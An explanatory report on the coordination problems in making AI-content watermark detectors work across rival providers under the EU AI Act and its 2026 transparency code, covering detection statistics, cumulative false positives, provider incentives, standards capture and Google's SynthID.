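# Requiring AI detectors to work across rival providers: the coordination problems

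## Why a detector usually works for one provider only

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot tell from human work. Many companies that offer these systems now put a machine-readable mark on the output so that software can recognise it later. A provider is a company or other body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a detector is software that checks content for a provider's marks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark what their systems generate and to make sure that others can detect it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that by that date about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the transparency code).

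These organisations have no mark in common. A newspaper editor with an image of unknown origin, for example, has to try one company's detector after another. If none of them finds a mark, the image may still come from a provider whose detector the editor did not try. Srinivasan described this problem in *Detecting AI fingerprints* (2024), and it persists. Interoperability is the ability to check content from many providers without knowing in advance which provider made it. It requires agreement among competitors, some of whom stand to gain more than others. The transparency code gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable.

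### Signed metadata and watermarks

Providers mark content in two main ways, and the one-provider problem is much worse for one of them.

Signed metadata is a record of origin attached to a file. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes how it works. The generating software computes a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. It puts the hash in a record with a statement such as "generated by model X" and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since. The best-known standard for such records is C2PA, named after the industry body that produces it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

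The public key can verify signatures but not produce them, so providers can share it freely. One program can therefore check records from any number of companies if it has a list of signers to trust. However, the record can be lost because it is attached to the content as metadata. A screenshot does not copy it, and many websites delete metadata from the files that users upload. A valid signature also does not guarantee that the signed statement is true.

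A watermark is a pattern hidden in the text, image, audio or video itself, so it stays with the content. Fritz describes three parts: an embedder that inserts the pattern, a key that determines where and how, and a detector that uses the same key or a related one. A good image watermark is invisible and survives resizing and compression.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses both methods. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, as it stood in early December 2026, anyone can use a free tool to check a file for Claude's signed metadata. But the detector for Claude's text watermark is in private preview, open only to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers. Access is limited because of how watermark detectors work.

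### A statistical test with a secret in it

In a simplified image watermark, the embedder can make a pixel slightly lighter or darker in 10,000 places without anyone noticing. A secret key assigns "lighter" or "darker" to each place in a random-looking pattern, and the embedder matches that pattern in 52% of places, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

A detector with the key counts the places where an image matches the key. An unmarked image matches in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50, and a marked image in about 5,200. If the operator sets the threshold at 5,116, the detector flags about 95% of marked images and, by chance, 1% of unmarked ones. That 1% is the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked images that the detector reports as marked.

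If a rival's detector checks the same marked image with a different key, the count falls back to about 5,000, because the two keys agree only by chance. That detector cannot distinguish the image from an unmarked one.

Small fragments are also harder to detect. In a fragment with only 400 usable places, the expected count is 208 for marked content and 200 for unmarked, with a standard deviation of 10, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate catches only about 6% of marked fragments.

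Deployed systems often use machine learning instead of an explicit list of preferences. Google DeepMind's image watermark, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues describe in *SynthID-Image* (2025), uses one neural network to add the mark to a finished picture and another, the decoder, to read it. An outsider without the decoder can't run the test. The test is still statistical. Gowal and colleagues compare detectors at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1%, and they also have to decide when a deployed detector should abstain instead of giving a verdict. Researchers normally fix an acceptable false-positive rate first, then measure how many marks the detector finds. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, gives one in 10,000 as a typical rate.

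Text is harder, mainly because it offers fewer free choices. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of Google's text watermark on two openly downloadable models. The detector caught 39% of marked 200-token passages (tokens are words or word fragments) and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token passages, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures come from one configuration of the public code, and the companies' own detectors may do better or worse.

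A positive result means that the content probably passed through a particular provider's system, but it does not identify the author. Anthropic warns that text Claude only proofread or translated can carry the mark, and that a missing mark does not prove that a human wrote the text. *Watermarking* (2026) says of watermark tests in general that quotation, mixed authorship and later editing all mean that marked text was not necessarily written by AI.

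### Why providers keep keys and decoders to themselves

Anyone who holds the key knows which choices the detector counts, and can reverse enough of them to remove the mark or imitate them in a genuine photograph so that it registers as AI-generated. A copy of a trained decoder helps an attacker in a similar way, because they can keep altering an image and checking the score. Even a public website that returns only yes or no allows some trial and error. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting the number of queries as one defence, and Srinivasan suggests a fee per query.

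Such defences also hinder honest users. A social network that wants to scan every upload needs a great many queries, and Gowal and colleagues expect that detection may run orders of magnitude more often than marking. Even without attackers, providers would have a reason to restrict access, because an unreliable text detector can mislead the people who use it. The transparency code allows them to limit access on that ground for now.

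Srinivasan points out that marked content itself leaks information about the watermark, so hiding the detector may protect it less than its owner hopes. Fritz prefers schemes that stay secure when everyone knows the method, and describes a dilemma over keys: if many parties hold them, attackers may get them too, but if few do, most people cannot check anything. Cryptographers have designed watermarks that anyone can verify with a public key but nobody can forge with it, which would make watermarks as open as signed metadata. But detection normally still requires a secret key, as it does for the only text watermark that Nemecek and colleagues found in use at consumer scale.

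Secrecy also means the public has to trust whoever runs the detector. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone would notice if the operator gave wrong answers. Legislators have mostly not addressed this question. Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 bills and laws, nearly all of them American and none later than January 2025. Fourteen required some form of hidden mark, and only two of those mentioned a detection process.

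### Three things a mandate can require

A study on AI-generated text for the European Commission (2026) defines interoperability as the feasibility of unified detection regardless of provider or technology. To achieve this, a government can require providers to use the same mark, a common way to query different detectors, or one shared detector. These options differ in who bears the costs and who holds the secrets.

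If providers must use the same mark, each has to embed a pattern that a single test can find. They have to share a key, or at least some component of the mark, because two companies using the same method with different keys still need two tests. Checking then becomes easy, but one leak exposes every provider, and any participant can forge a mark that looks like another's. Srinivasan argues for a distinct mark for each model for this reason, and because it lets people trace content to the model that made it. A two-layer mark might ease the conflict. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proposes using part of a text to signal that a watermark is present and other parts to identify the source. The proposal concerns the many keys of a single system, but rival companies could in principle share the first layer and keep the second private.

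With a common way to query different detectors, every provider keeps its own mark, key and detector. The common method may be a public registry of detection services, a standard format for questions and answers, or a signpost, meaning a publicly readable mark in the content that identifies which detector to use. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, explains that the transparency code accepts solutions of this kind. Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc have tested a signpost for images. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes a version in which open-source code in a browser finds the signpost, which identifies the other watermark in the image, and the browser then loads the right reader. Providers give up little, but detection fails if an edit destroys the signpost, if a provider refuses the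 query, or if a provider goes out of business and switches off its detector.

Providers could go further and hand their keys or decoders to a common operator, which would run one shared detector and return a single answer. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector of this sort covering every language model registered on the EU market, but notes that little research had addressed interoperability. Fritz discusses a looser version, a clearinghouse where providers register their methods so that platforms and police can obtain them. A common operator could keep detection running after a provider closes, but it would hold every participant's secrets in one place. It would also need funding, and Srinivasan considers user fees and provider dues without finding an obvious answer.

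### What twenty detectors do to the error rate

Suppose the newspaper editor can reach 20 detectors and runs them all, treating any positive as a sign of AI. Each has a false-positive rate of 1%. An unmarked photograph passes one detector with probability 0.99, and if the errors are independent it passes all 20 with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The chance that at least one detector wrongly flags it is

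1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18.

Out of 10,000 unmarked photographs, about 1,800 would come back with a false report. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| False-positive rate of each detector | 1 detector | 5 detectors | 20 detectors | 100 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

If the detectors tend to fail on the same items, their combined false positive rate is lower than if their errors were independent, though never lower than that of a single detector. Twenty detectors with a 1% rate each cannot exceed 20% combined, however their errors overlap. False positives also accumulate within a single company that gives each user or purpose a separate watermark key. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* finds that false positives rise with the number of keys,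 and *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* shows that the risk of blaming the wrong user grows with the number of users.

The editor can reduce false positives by requiring two forensic detectors to agree, since these look for general traces of AI generation and need no mark. In a test of three detectors on 4,000 images, reported in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), requiring two to agree cut the number of false positives per true positive from 0.22 to 0.02. This doesn't work for watermark detectors. An image from one provider should set off only that provider's detector, so requiring agreement would throw out nearly every correct result.

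The other obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. To bring the combined false-positive rate for 20 detectors back to 1%, each detector's rate must fall to about 0.05%. In the simplified image example, that means raising the threshold from 5,116 agreements to about 5,164, which reduces the share of marked images caught from 95% to 76%. The loss is greater for weak marks. If the scores in the text experiment by Nemecek and colleagues follow normal curves of equal width, the stricter setting would cut detection from 39% to about 11% at 200 tokens, and from 56–59% to 21–23% at 400. The figures for the stricter setting are calculated, not measured, and the loss is smaller if scores vary more among marked passages than among unmarked ones.

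So the choice of mandate affects accuracy as well as convenience. A common mark needs one test. A reliable signpost also leaves one main test, though the signpost can add errors of its own. If a registry sends each query to every detector, false positives accumulate across the tests. The same happens with a shared detector that runs 20 separate tests behind a single web page, unless its operator sets the thresholds to limit the combined false positive rate.

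### Two reasons for a firm to hold back

Even if the engineering works, companies still have to want to mark their output. Two small models show how much their willingness to do so can vary. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

In the first model, marking brings the firm that does it a private benefit of 3, perhaps because business customers want output they can verify. It costs 1 to build and run. It also drives some customers to rivals that do not mark, a loss of 4u, where u is the share of rivals that leave their output unmarked. The net gain from marking is

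3 − 1 − 4u = 2 − 4u,

which is positive only if u is below one half. When all the rivals mark, a firm gains 2 by marking and has no reason to stop. When none of them do, it loses 2 by going first. "All mark" and "none mark" are both stable, even though every firm is better off in the former.

The second model differs only in that every firm receives the benefit of 3 whether or not it marks, for instance through greater public trust in online content. A firm that marks still pays the cost of 1 and loses 4u in custom, so at every value of u it would do better to free-ride, receiving the same benefit without marking.

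| Share of rivals that do not mark (u) | Gain from marking, private benefit | Gain from marking, shared benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −1 |
| ½ | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | −2 | −5 |

The two models imply different kinds of law. With a private benefit, a regulator needs to get more than half the market to mark. A common deadline that firms believe in may be enough, or an initial penalty slightly above 2, which is no longer needed once every firm marks. With a shared benefit, only a penalty above 1 + 4u changes a firm's choice. That is more than 5 when nobody else marks and more than 1 when everybody else does, so a penalty has to remain for as long as the law is meant to hold. These are expected penalties, so if the regulator catches half of the offenders, the fine has to be twice as large.

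Real markets probably mix the two. Fritz expects that if all the major companies mark their output, people will come to distrust unmarked content, which gives smaller firms a reason to follow. This matches the first model, except that the benefit of marking grows as more companies do it. Fritz presents this as likely but gives no data. Fábrega and colleagues, by contrast, think marking is unlikely to fit providers' business interests without outside pressure. There is some evidence that marking loses customers. Nemecek and colleagues cite press reports of users cancelling subscriptions after Anthropic announced its text watermark, though such reports don't show what share of users cancelled.

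Interoperability may shift a market from the first model towards the second. A company with a good detector can sell verifiable output as an advantage over competitors. Once detection works across all providers, its competitors share part of that advantage, including those that did little to build the system. A leading company could therefore be willing to mark its content but have reasons to resist connecting its detector to the others.

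### Standards capture

Each of the three mandates needs a technical standard, and most of the companies that know enough to write one will be bound by it. Some of them could take control of the standard and shape it to their own advantage, which is called standards capture. With a common mark, a company that did this could get its own method chosen. With a common way to query detectors, it could control which services the registry lists, and with a shared detector, it could become the operator.

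Large firms would be on a drafting committee for their expertise anyway, so their presence doesn't prove capture. Evidence of capture has to show both control and advantage. Minutes, voting rules and vetoes can show control, as can the power to decide whose certificates other people's software accepts. Advantage is harder to establish. Telling signs would include a rule that raises rivals' costs without improving detection, a requirement that only a drafter's patented method can meet, or the rejection of a cheaper alternative that did equally well in the same tests.

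Fritz describes C2PA as an open, royalty-free specification that its members developed largely in private. Signing certificates can be expensive, and Adobe introduced a list of "known certificates" that, in Fritz's judgement, makes the system opaque and centred on vendors. The private drafting and Adobe's list are evidence of control, and expensive certificates burden small firms most. Showing that this is capture would also require evidence that the drafters gained from these choices at their rivals' expense, and that a more open process would have made different ones.

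## The EU requirement that watermark detectors work together by February 2027

The February 2027 deadline comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text and make them detectable. Providers' technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

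That qualification matters more for interoperability than for the other three requirements. A company working alone can make its watermark harder to remove, but it can't connect its detector to its rivals' detectors until they agree on a method. Until then, each company can argue that interoperability is not yet feasible. Article 50 doesn't define the term or specify who has to act first.

### A binding duty and a voluntary code

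The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, supplies the missing detail for organisations that sign it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the AI Act, appointed the six independent experts who wrote it, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026 after three rounds of consultation. In the code, "will" marks measures that are mandatory for signatories that want to comply with Article 50(2), while "encouraged" and "may" mark optional ones.

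Signing the code is voluntary. It adds no duties to those in the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a question-and-answer page with the same title as the code. Enforcement is more predictable for signatories because it will focus on whether they keep to the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission (2026) and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have assessed the code as adequate, but even full adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duty.

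Under Article 99 of the Act, a company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount is the limit. A regulator cannot fine a signatory merely for breaking a voluntary code, but if the signatory ignores one of the code's mandatory measures, the regulator has grounds to argue that it has breached the Act. These fines are maximums, and the expected penalty for failing to make detectors interoperable is lower because that requirement is qualified by the words "technically feasible".

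Article 50(2) took effect on 2 August 2026 for newly released systems. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The date of 2 February 2027 appears only in the code, not in the law, and applies only to making watermark detectors work together. Signatories therefore have a few extra months to do something the Act already requires in principle. The code's justification is that, except for signed metadata, no standards or best practices for interoperability existed when it was published.

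The February deadline does not apply to providers that have not signed, but it may still affect them. If dozens of signatories have working connections by then, non-signatories will find it harder to argue that such connections are infeasible or beyond the state of the art.

### The four solutions in Measure 3.4

The interoperability rules are in Measure 3.4 of the code. For signed metadata, signatories must adopt established standards from the start. For watermarks, they must first publish information on how others can reach and integrate their detectors. By 2 February 2027 they must also implement at least one of the following:

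- a publicly available, industry-standard interface through which a program can send queries to different detectors and interpret the answers;
- a signpost in the content, or a similar public mechanism, that indicates which detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a consortium of signatories, which any other signatory can join;
- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability between signatories.

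Whichever of the four options companies choose must not weaken the other watermarks in the content and must include safeguards against misuse. None of the options requires companies to use the same watermark.

Suppose the newspaper editor receives a picture of a flooded airport. Provider B's image generator made it, and a screenshot later removed the signed metadata but left B's watermark. Twenty signatories have their own detectors, and the editor does not know which signatory to ask.

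If the providers all use the standard interface, the editor uploads the picture to a checking program, which might belong to a provider, a news agency or a software company. The program sends the same query to all 20 detectors and combines the results. B's detector reports a watermark and the others, if they make no mistakes, report none. This takes the editor very little work, but 20 companies each run a test, and they all receive a copy of the picture unless the program can send less than the full picture. For a genuine photograph, the chance that at least one detector wrongly reports a watermark is 18%, as calculated earlier for 20 independent detectors with a 1% error rate. Bontcheva and colleagues try to limit the traffic by forbidding signatories that use this interface from sending queries they could have avoided by reading a signpost.

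With signposts, the program first looks for the public mark. It finds B's, sends the picture to B and gets its answer from a single test, so the other 19 companies never see the picture. But a mark that everyone can read is also easier to erase or copy. The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concedes that a public mark "cannot provide security guarantees" and exempts it from the requirement to withstand deliberate attacks.

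The damage depends on the kind of tampering. If someone copies B's signpost onto a genuine photograph, the program wastes one query, because B's detector won't find the secret watermark. If someone erases the signpost, B's watermark survives, but the program can't tell which detector to send the picture to. If someone replaces B's signpost with another company's, the program queries the wrong detector, which correctly reports that its own watermark is absent.

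If a program queried all 20 detectors whenever a picture had no signpost, it would send every genuine photograph to every provider, because genuine photographs have no signposts either. Signposts save work and reduce errors only if the program stops when it finds none, which means missing some AI-generated pictures that people have edited or tampered with.

If B belongs to a consortium, the editor uploads the picture to the consortium's detector and gets one answer. The code requires the consortium to admit any signatory that wants to join, including small firms, subject to safeguards for confidential technical information. It leaves the consortium's internal design open. Members could entrust their decoders to an operator, so that only the operator needs to see the picture, or the operator could forward the picture to each member's own detector. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting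 AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) describes a central forwarding service for text. The service checks for signed metadata and, if it finds none that is valid, sends the text to each provider's detector. A service that forwards content has the same error and privacy problems as the standard interface.

It is unclear which solutions would count as "comparable". Companies that share a watermark, as some of Google's competitors do by using its SynthID, might argue that a single detector for all of them qualifies. A provider might also propose a watermark that anyone can verify with a public key. Puccetti notes that existing public-key designs for text are less robust than secret-key ones. Each provider's watermark would also still need a separate test. The authorities will have to decide such cases without an agreed benchmark.

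### What happens if companies choose different solutions

Each signatory may choose its own method. If eight of the 20 providers used signposts, seven used the standard interface and five formed a consortium, all 20 could comply with the code. But the editor's program would then have to read signposts, query the interface and submit the picture to the consortium.

For a genuine photograph, the program would find no signpost and skip the eight providers that use them. The other 12 detectors would still each run a test. With a 1% false-positive rate each and independent errors, the chance of at least one false report is

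1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11,

or 11%, ignoring any errors by the signpost reader. If the program does not trust missing signposts and queries the eight as well, the figure goes back to 18%.

So a mixture can work if somebody builds the program that joins the parts. The code does not quite require this. A consortium's detector must be able to work with other detection solutions, and software for the standard interface should be able to support signposts. But these duties fall on each signatory separately, and none of them has to provide a single place where the editor can check everything. Signatories are only "encouraged" to enter their detectors in public registries "that may be created". Two groups of companies could adopt incompatible signposts and each still argue that they comply, at least until a common standard emerges. Signatories must then adopt that standard in a timely manner, to the extent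 that it is technically feasible and their systems need it.

Companies also have reasons to choose different solutions. A large provider with a sophisticated detector can keep it in-house behind a standard interface. A small provider may prefer to join a consortium, or to rely on the detector of the company whose model it uses, which the code allows. If these guesses about incentives are right, a mixture of solutions is more likely than agreement on one.

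The code also doesn't control the combined error rate. Each signatory must show low error rates for its own marks, tested partly on other content, which may include the output of other AI systems. But the code sets no maximum error rate and makes nobody responsible for adjusting thresholds when 20 detectors check the same photograph. Detectors also don't have to report a confidence level. The result must indicate, where feasible, whether it rests on metadata, a watermark or forensic detection, but a checking program that receives a yes with no confidence level from one company and 19 noes from others can't calculate how likely the yes is to be correct. Publishing each detector's false-positive rate in a standard form would be an easy remedy.

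### Who pays and who sees the picture

Signatories must offer detection free of charge, with one exception. A provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run, as long as the fee is reasonable and in proportion to the operating costs. Even then, it must give free, unlimited queries to regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions, civil-society groups and "trusted flaggers", which are organisations with official status for reporting illegal content online. The editor would therefore pay nothing in any of the cases above.

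Social networks are not on that list, and small providers may charge them. Large providers are not allowed to, but the code encourages all signatories to use standard security practices such as rate limits, so a large provider could still turn away much of a network's traffic. Because journalists and researchers get unlimited access, an attacker could pose as a researcher to get around such limits, so providers will have to check who is requesting access.

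Puccetti found that the computing costs of detection for text are small compared with the cost of generating it, and concluded that providers, not end-users, should bear them. This conclusion covers the cost of each test but not the number of tests, which depends heavily on how the detectors connect. Suppose a platform submits a million images a day, of which 50,000 carry a mark. If every image goes to all 20 detectors, the providers together run 20 million tests, and a company whose generator made 500 of the images runs as many as one whose generator made 20,000. With reliable signposts, and a platform that trusts them, the total falls to 50,000 and each company tests only what it produced. The standard interface therefore shifts costs towards providers with little output, and the permission to charge heavy users relieves only some of them.

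Privacy also becomes harder to protect with each additional detector, because another company may receive the picture. This matters to an editor who has, for example, a leaked photograph that could identify a source. Bontcheva and colleagues' code requires signatories to treat submitted content as privacy-sensitive, to use it only for detection apart from a few purposes such as preventing abuse, and to delete it immediately afterwards. They may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time. The code encourages them to ask, where feasible, for data derived from the picture that does not reveal what it shows. Detectors should still work if the editor blurs faces before uploading.

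These rules bind only signatories of the code. A detector run by a non-signatory still falls under EU data protection law. The second draft of the code would have required detection to run on the user's own computer or on servers in the EU. The final text requires only that a cloud service be accessible to users in the EU and comply with the rules on sending personal data abroad, although Freshfields' summary of the final version still lists the earlier requirement.

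The editor may also need to prove later what a detector reported. On request, a signatory must supply a digitally signed result with a hash of the picture, an identifier for the detector and the time. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise content marked under the old system. If the provider closes down without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities, who can then check old content, although the editor can no longer do so directly.

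### How the Commission's experts rated the techniques

The Commission ordered expert studies before and during the drafting, and two of them assess how well each technique works across providers. In an October 2025 study of images and video, Fritz considers signed metadata the strongest in this respect because it has an open standard, though vendor-specific requirements could still divide its users. Watermarks work less well across providers, and although a platform could run a suite of detectors, Fritz thinks this could quickly become impractical.

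Fritz doubts that the EU should force every provider to use the same watermark. The study recommends standardising the format for detection, or agreeing on a small number of watermarking methods that have passed common tests. It also suggests a standard way to state which type of watermark an item contains, essentially the signpost, so that software can apply the right method.

Puccetti, who completed the text study in January 2026, rates techniques on a five-point scale. No technique received the top rating, "full interoperability", which is for a technique that others can use once everyone has agreed on a standard.

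| Technique for marking or detecting text | Rating | What limits its use across providers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | 4, mutual | Others need to know the method, but no secrets |
| Forensic detection | 4, mutual | Others need each provider's detection method |
| Watermark | 3, agreement-based | Others need the method and the provider's secret key |
| Watermark built into a model's parameters | 2, limited | Connecting detectors brings little gain |
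| Log of everything a system has generated | 2, limited | Providers would have to share their stored text |

The ratings are one expert's judgement, not experimental results, and Puccetti stresses that little research exists on the subject. They measure only whether outsiders could use a technique. Forensic detection scores well because a provider can hand over its detector, but Puccetti adds that a public detector becomes easier to evade. The transparency code treats forensic detectors as optional because its drafters did not consider them mature enough.

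Companies could make their watermark detectors work together by sharing secrets, which most of them will not want to do, or by answering queries about their own marks. Puccetti's main conclusion is that no technique for text can meet the requirement without agreement among providers and between providers and the authorities.

### How a compulsory public mark became optional

The three versions of the code differ most in how much they leave to such agreement. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) asked signatories with their own marking systems to work towards shared detectors. Companies could instead include information in the output or its metadata about how to check it. The draft set no date for either option, and it asked for technical advice on creating a shared detector.

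The second draft, in March 2026, was far more specific. It required all AI-generated audio, images and video to carry a publicly readable watermark in addition to the secret one. The public watermark would indicate whose detector to use and contain an identifier for the item's metadata. Signatories would also help the Commission build a shared repository of public marks and detector addresses. They would cooperate on a common interface that gave access to every provider's detector and could run on an ordinary computer. The Commission would later examine whether the EU should set up such an interface for the whole Union.

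| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly readable watermark | One possible method | Compulsory for audio, images and video | One of several options |
| Shared infrastructure | Work towards shared detectors, or an alternative | Repository and common interface, with the Commission | Optional consortium; registries encouraged |
| Deadline for connecting watermark detectors | None of its own | None of its own | 2 February 2027 |
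| Charges for detection | None | None | Allowed for small providers facing heavy use |
| Confidence in the result | Scores required | Indication required where feasible | Not required |

Freshfields describes the final version as softening the rule on public watermarks and strengthening the duty of interoperability. Both descriptions are fair, because signatories now have a firm deadline but can meet it with methods that may not work together. The March draft, by contrast, would have given every detector the same first step for audio, images and video.

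The final text does not explain the change or attribute it to anyone. The second draft said that the public mark helps people check content that has lost its metadata, but acknowledged that it offers no security. Another objection may have been that two watermarks in one file could interfere with each other. That would fit the final version's condition that an interoperability solution must not make other watermarks less robust.

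Before the March draft included a public watermark, some participants in the expert studies had already objected to uniform solutions in general. At a workshop for Puccetti's study, participants said that a central detection service might demand too much of providers, because all of them would have to meet one strict standard. Puccetti responded with a looser design in which several trusted organisations each run a service, though the public would then have no single place to go. The group behind JPEG Trust, a framework for establishing the authenticity of media files, told Fritz that it supported watermarking but wanted flexible solutions rather than one universal method.

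The EU made the public watermark optional. A compulsory one would have done little against organised disinformation, because a determined forger could have removed it. But most pictures that lose their metadata lose it through ordinary sharing. For these pictures, a compulsory watermark would probably have saved the editor most of the work, as long as it survived ordinary editing.

The change also means that the companies bound by the code will, in practice, write much of the standard. The independent experts who drafted the code left others to design the "industry standard" interface, the signposts and the consortium's rules. Large signatories could use this to shape the standard in their own favour, though they cannot keep rival signatories out of a consortium, because it must admit every signatory.

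### Who has signed, and what they have chosen

On 18 November 2026 the European Commission counted 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, and 56 had signed both that section and the one for organisations that publish AI-generated content. Besides the five large American companies named earlier, the 103 include Mistral, Cohere, the image-generator company Black Forest Labs, the video-avatar company Synthesia, Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona. Companies that only sell marking or detection tools can also sign the provider section, and many providers may use a detector from the company that supplies their model. The editor would therefore probably have to reach far fewer than 103 separate detectors.

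Several important companies are missing from the list, including xAI, Midjourney, Apple and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Among Chinese companies, the computer maker Lenovo has signed, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek have not. Adobe and Digimarc, which tested the image signpost mentioned earlier, have not signed either.

Article 50(2) still applies to any of these companies that offers a generative system in the EU, whether or not it signs. A company that doesn't sign may still mark its output and provide a good detector, but it has no obligation to connect that detector by February and can wait to see which solution the signatories choose. This is a mild form of free-riding, because signatories pay to develop connections that latecomers can adopt once they work. In the meantime, if the picture of the flooded airport came from Midjourney, the editor would find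 nothing with the signatories' detectors, even if they all worked perfectly.

The Commission planned to launch two task forces for signatories in September 2026 to exchange good practice and advance the technology. Its page, updated on 18 November, still described the launch as a future event. Joining is optional, but members could have considerable influence. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the AI Office to consult the relevant task force before it endorses the benchmarks for judging watermarks and detectors. A company that wants to replace the prescribed marks with its own technique will eventually have to justify the change using recognised benchmarks of this kind.

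The Commission's list does not show which of the four solutions each signatory has chosen, and the code does not require signatories to announce their choice in advance. On 18 November, signatories had 76 days left. The standard interface depends on a published industry standard, and a consortium needs partners and a contract. A signpost is the easiest of the three to introduce alone, since one company can add a public mark to its output and publish the software that reads it. That may make signposts attractive to companies short of time, and if each designs its own, the editor will need a program that can read them all.

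## Google's SynthID and its adoption by competitors

The transparency code lets every signatory keep its own watermark, but some of the largest AI companies already share SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for images, audio, video and text. Google introduced the image version in August 2023 and at first marked only its own output. Its first outside partner was the chipmaker NVIDIA, which began marking videos from its Cosmos model in 2025, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*.

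OpenAI followed on 19 May 2026, announcing in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface would carry SynthID. It added audio on 31 July. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* called OpenAI's adoption the technology's first use in a major rival's output. Heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* reported the same month that ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao had also said they would join. Apple announced its plans in September. Chawake's *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* (2026) explained that Apple's iPhone software iOS 27.2 marks pictures from the Image Playground generator and some photographs that users edit with AI.

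Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reported in late 2025 that over 20 billion items had been marked with SynthID. By October 2026, Google counted more than 180 billion images and videos, plus about 240,000 years of audio, as Ben reported in *KI-Bilder erkennen* (2026). These figures measure how much content was marked, not how often the marks were successfully detected, and Ben doesn't separate Google's content from its partners'.

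Although no law required any of these companies to choose SynthID, OpenAI's announcement came less than three months before the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content took effect. The deadline may therefore have mattered as much as the quality of Google's technology.

### How SynthID marks and reads an image

Rivals can adopt SynthID for images without changing their generators, because its encoder changes the finished picture. Some other watermarks alter how a model produces the picture, so adding them requires access to the model. Gowal and colleagues chose to mark finished pictures so that one watermark could cover all of Google's present and future image models, and the method works equally well for another company's models.

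They train the encoder, f, and the decoder, g, together. For a picture x and a random edit T, such as cropping or compression, training looks for the pair that minimises

average of [error of g on T(f(x)) + error of g on T(x)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

The first error occurs when the decoder misses a marked picture, and the second when it flags an unmarked one. The condition keeps d, the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, below a limit ε. Raising ε would make the mark easier for the decoder to detect but also easier for people to see.

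The mark can also carry a message, called the payload, which can identify the company that made the picture. In SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, the payload is 136 bits long. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 common kinds of edit. It detected 99.98% of the marked pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the best published alternative detected about 91%. Google ran the comparison itself and used publicly available models, so it doesn't show how SynthID compares with other companies' private systems. The test also covered only ordinary edits, not deliberate attacks.

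Editing an image damages the watermark's payload more easily than it hides the mark itself. In tests that combined several edits at their most severe settings, the decoder still found 98% of the marks but read only 89.5% of the payload bits correctly, which is about 14 wrong bits out of 136. A company's identity should usually remain readable, because four bits can distinguish 16 companies and an encoder could repeat them 34 times. An identifier for each picture needs many more bits, which leaves less room for repetition, so it would be lost under milder editing.

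### Who holds the keys and decoders

An October 2025 Google paper by Gowal and colleagues describes a service in which all customers use the same watermarking system, with a different payload for each. A customer can let its own users check for watermarks, or Google can give the customer only the encoder and keep the decoder. But the paper predates the OpenAI agreement and does not give any partner's terms. OpenAI's announcement and documentation don't mention a price, the length of the agreement or whether OpenAI has its own key.

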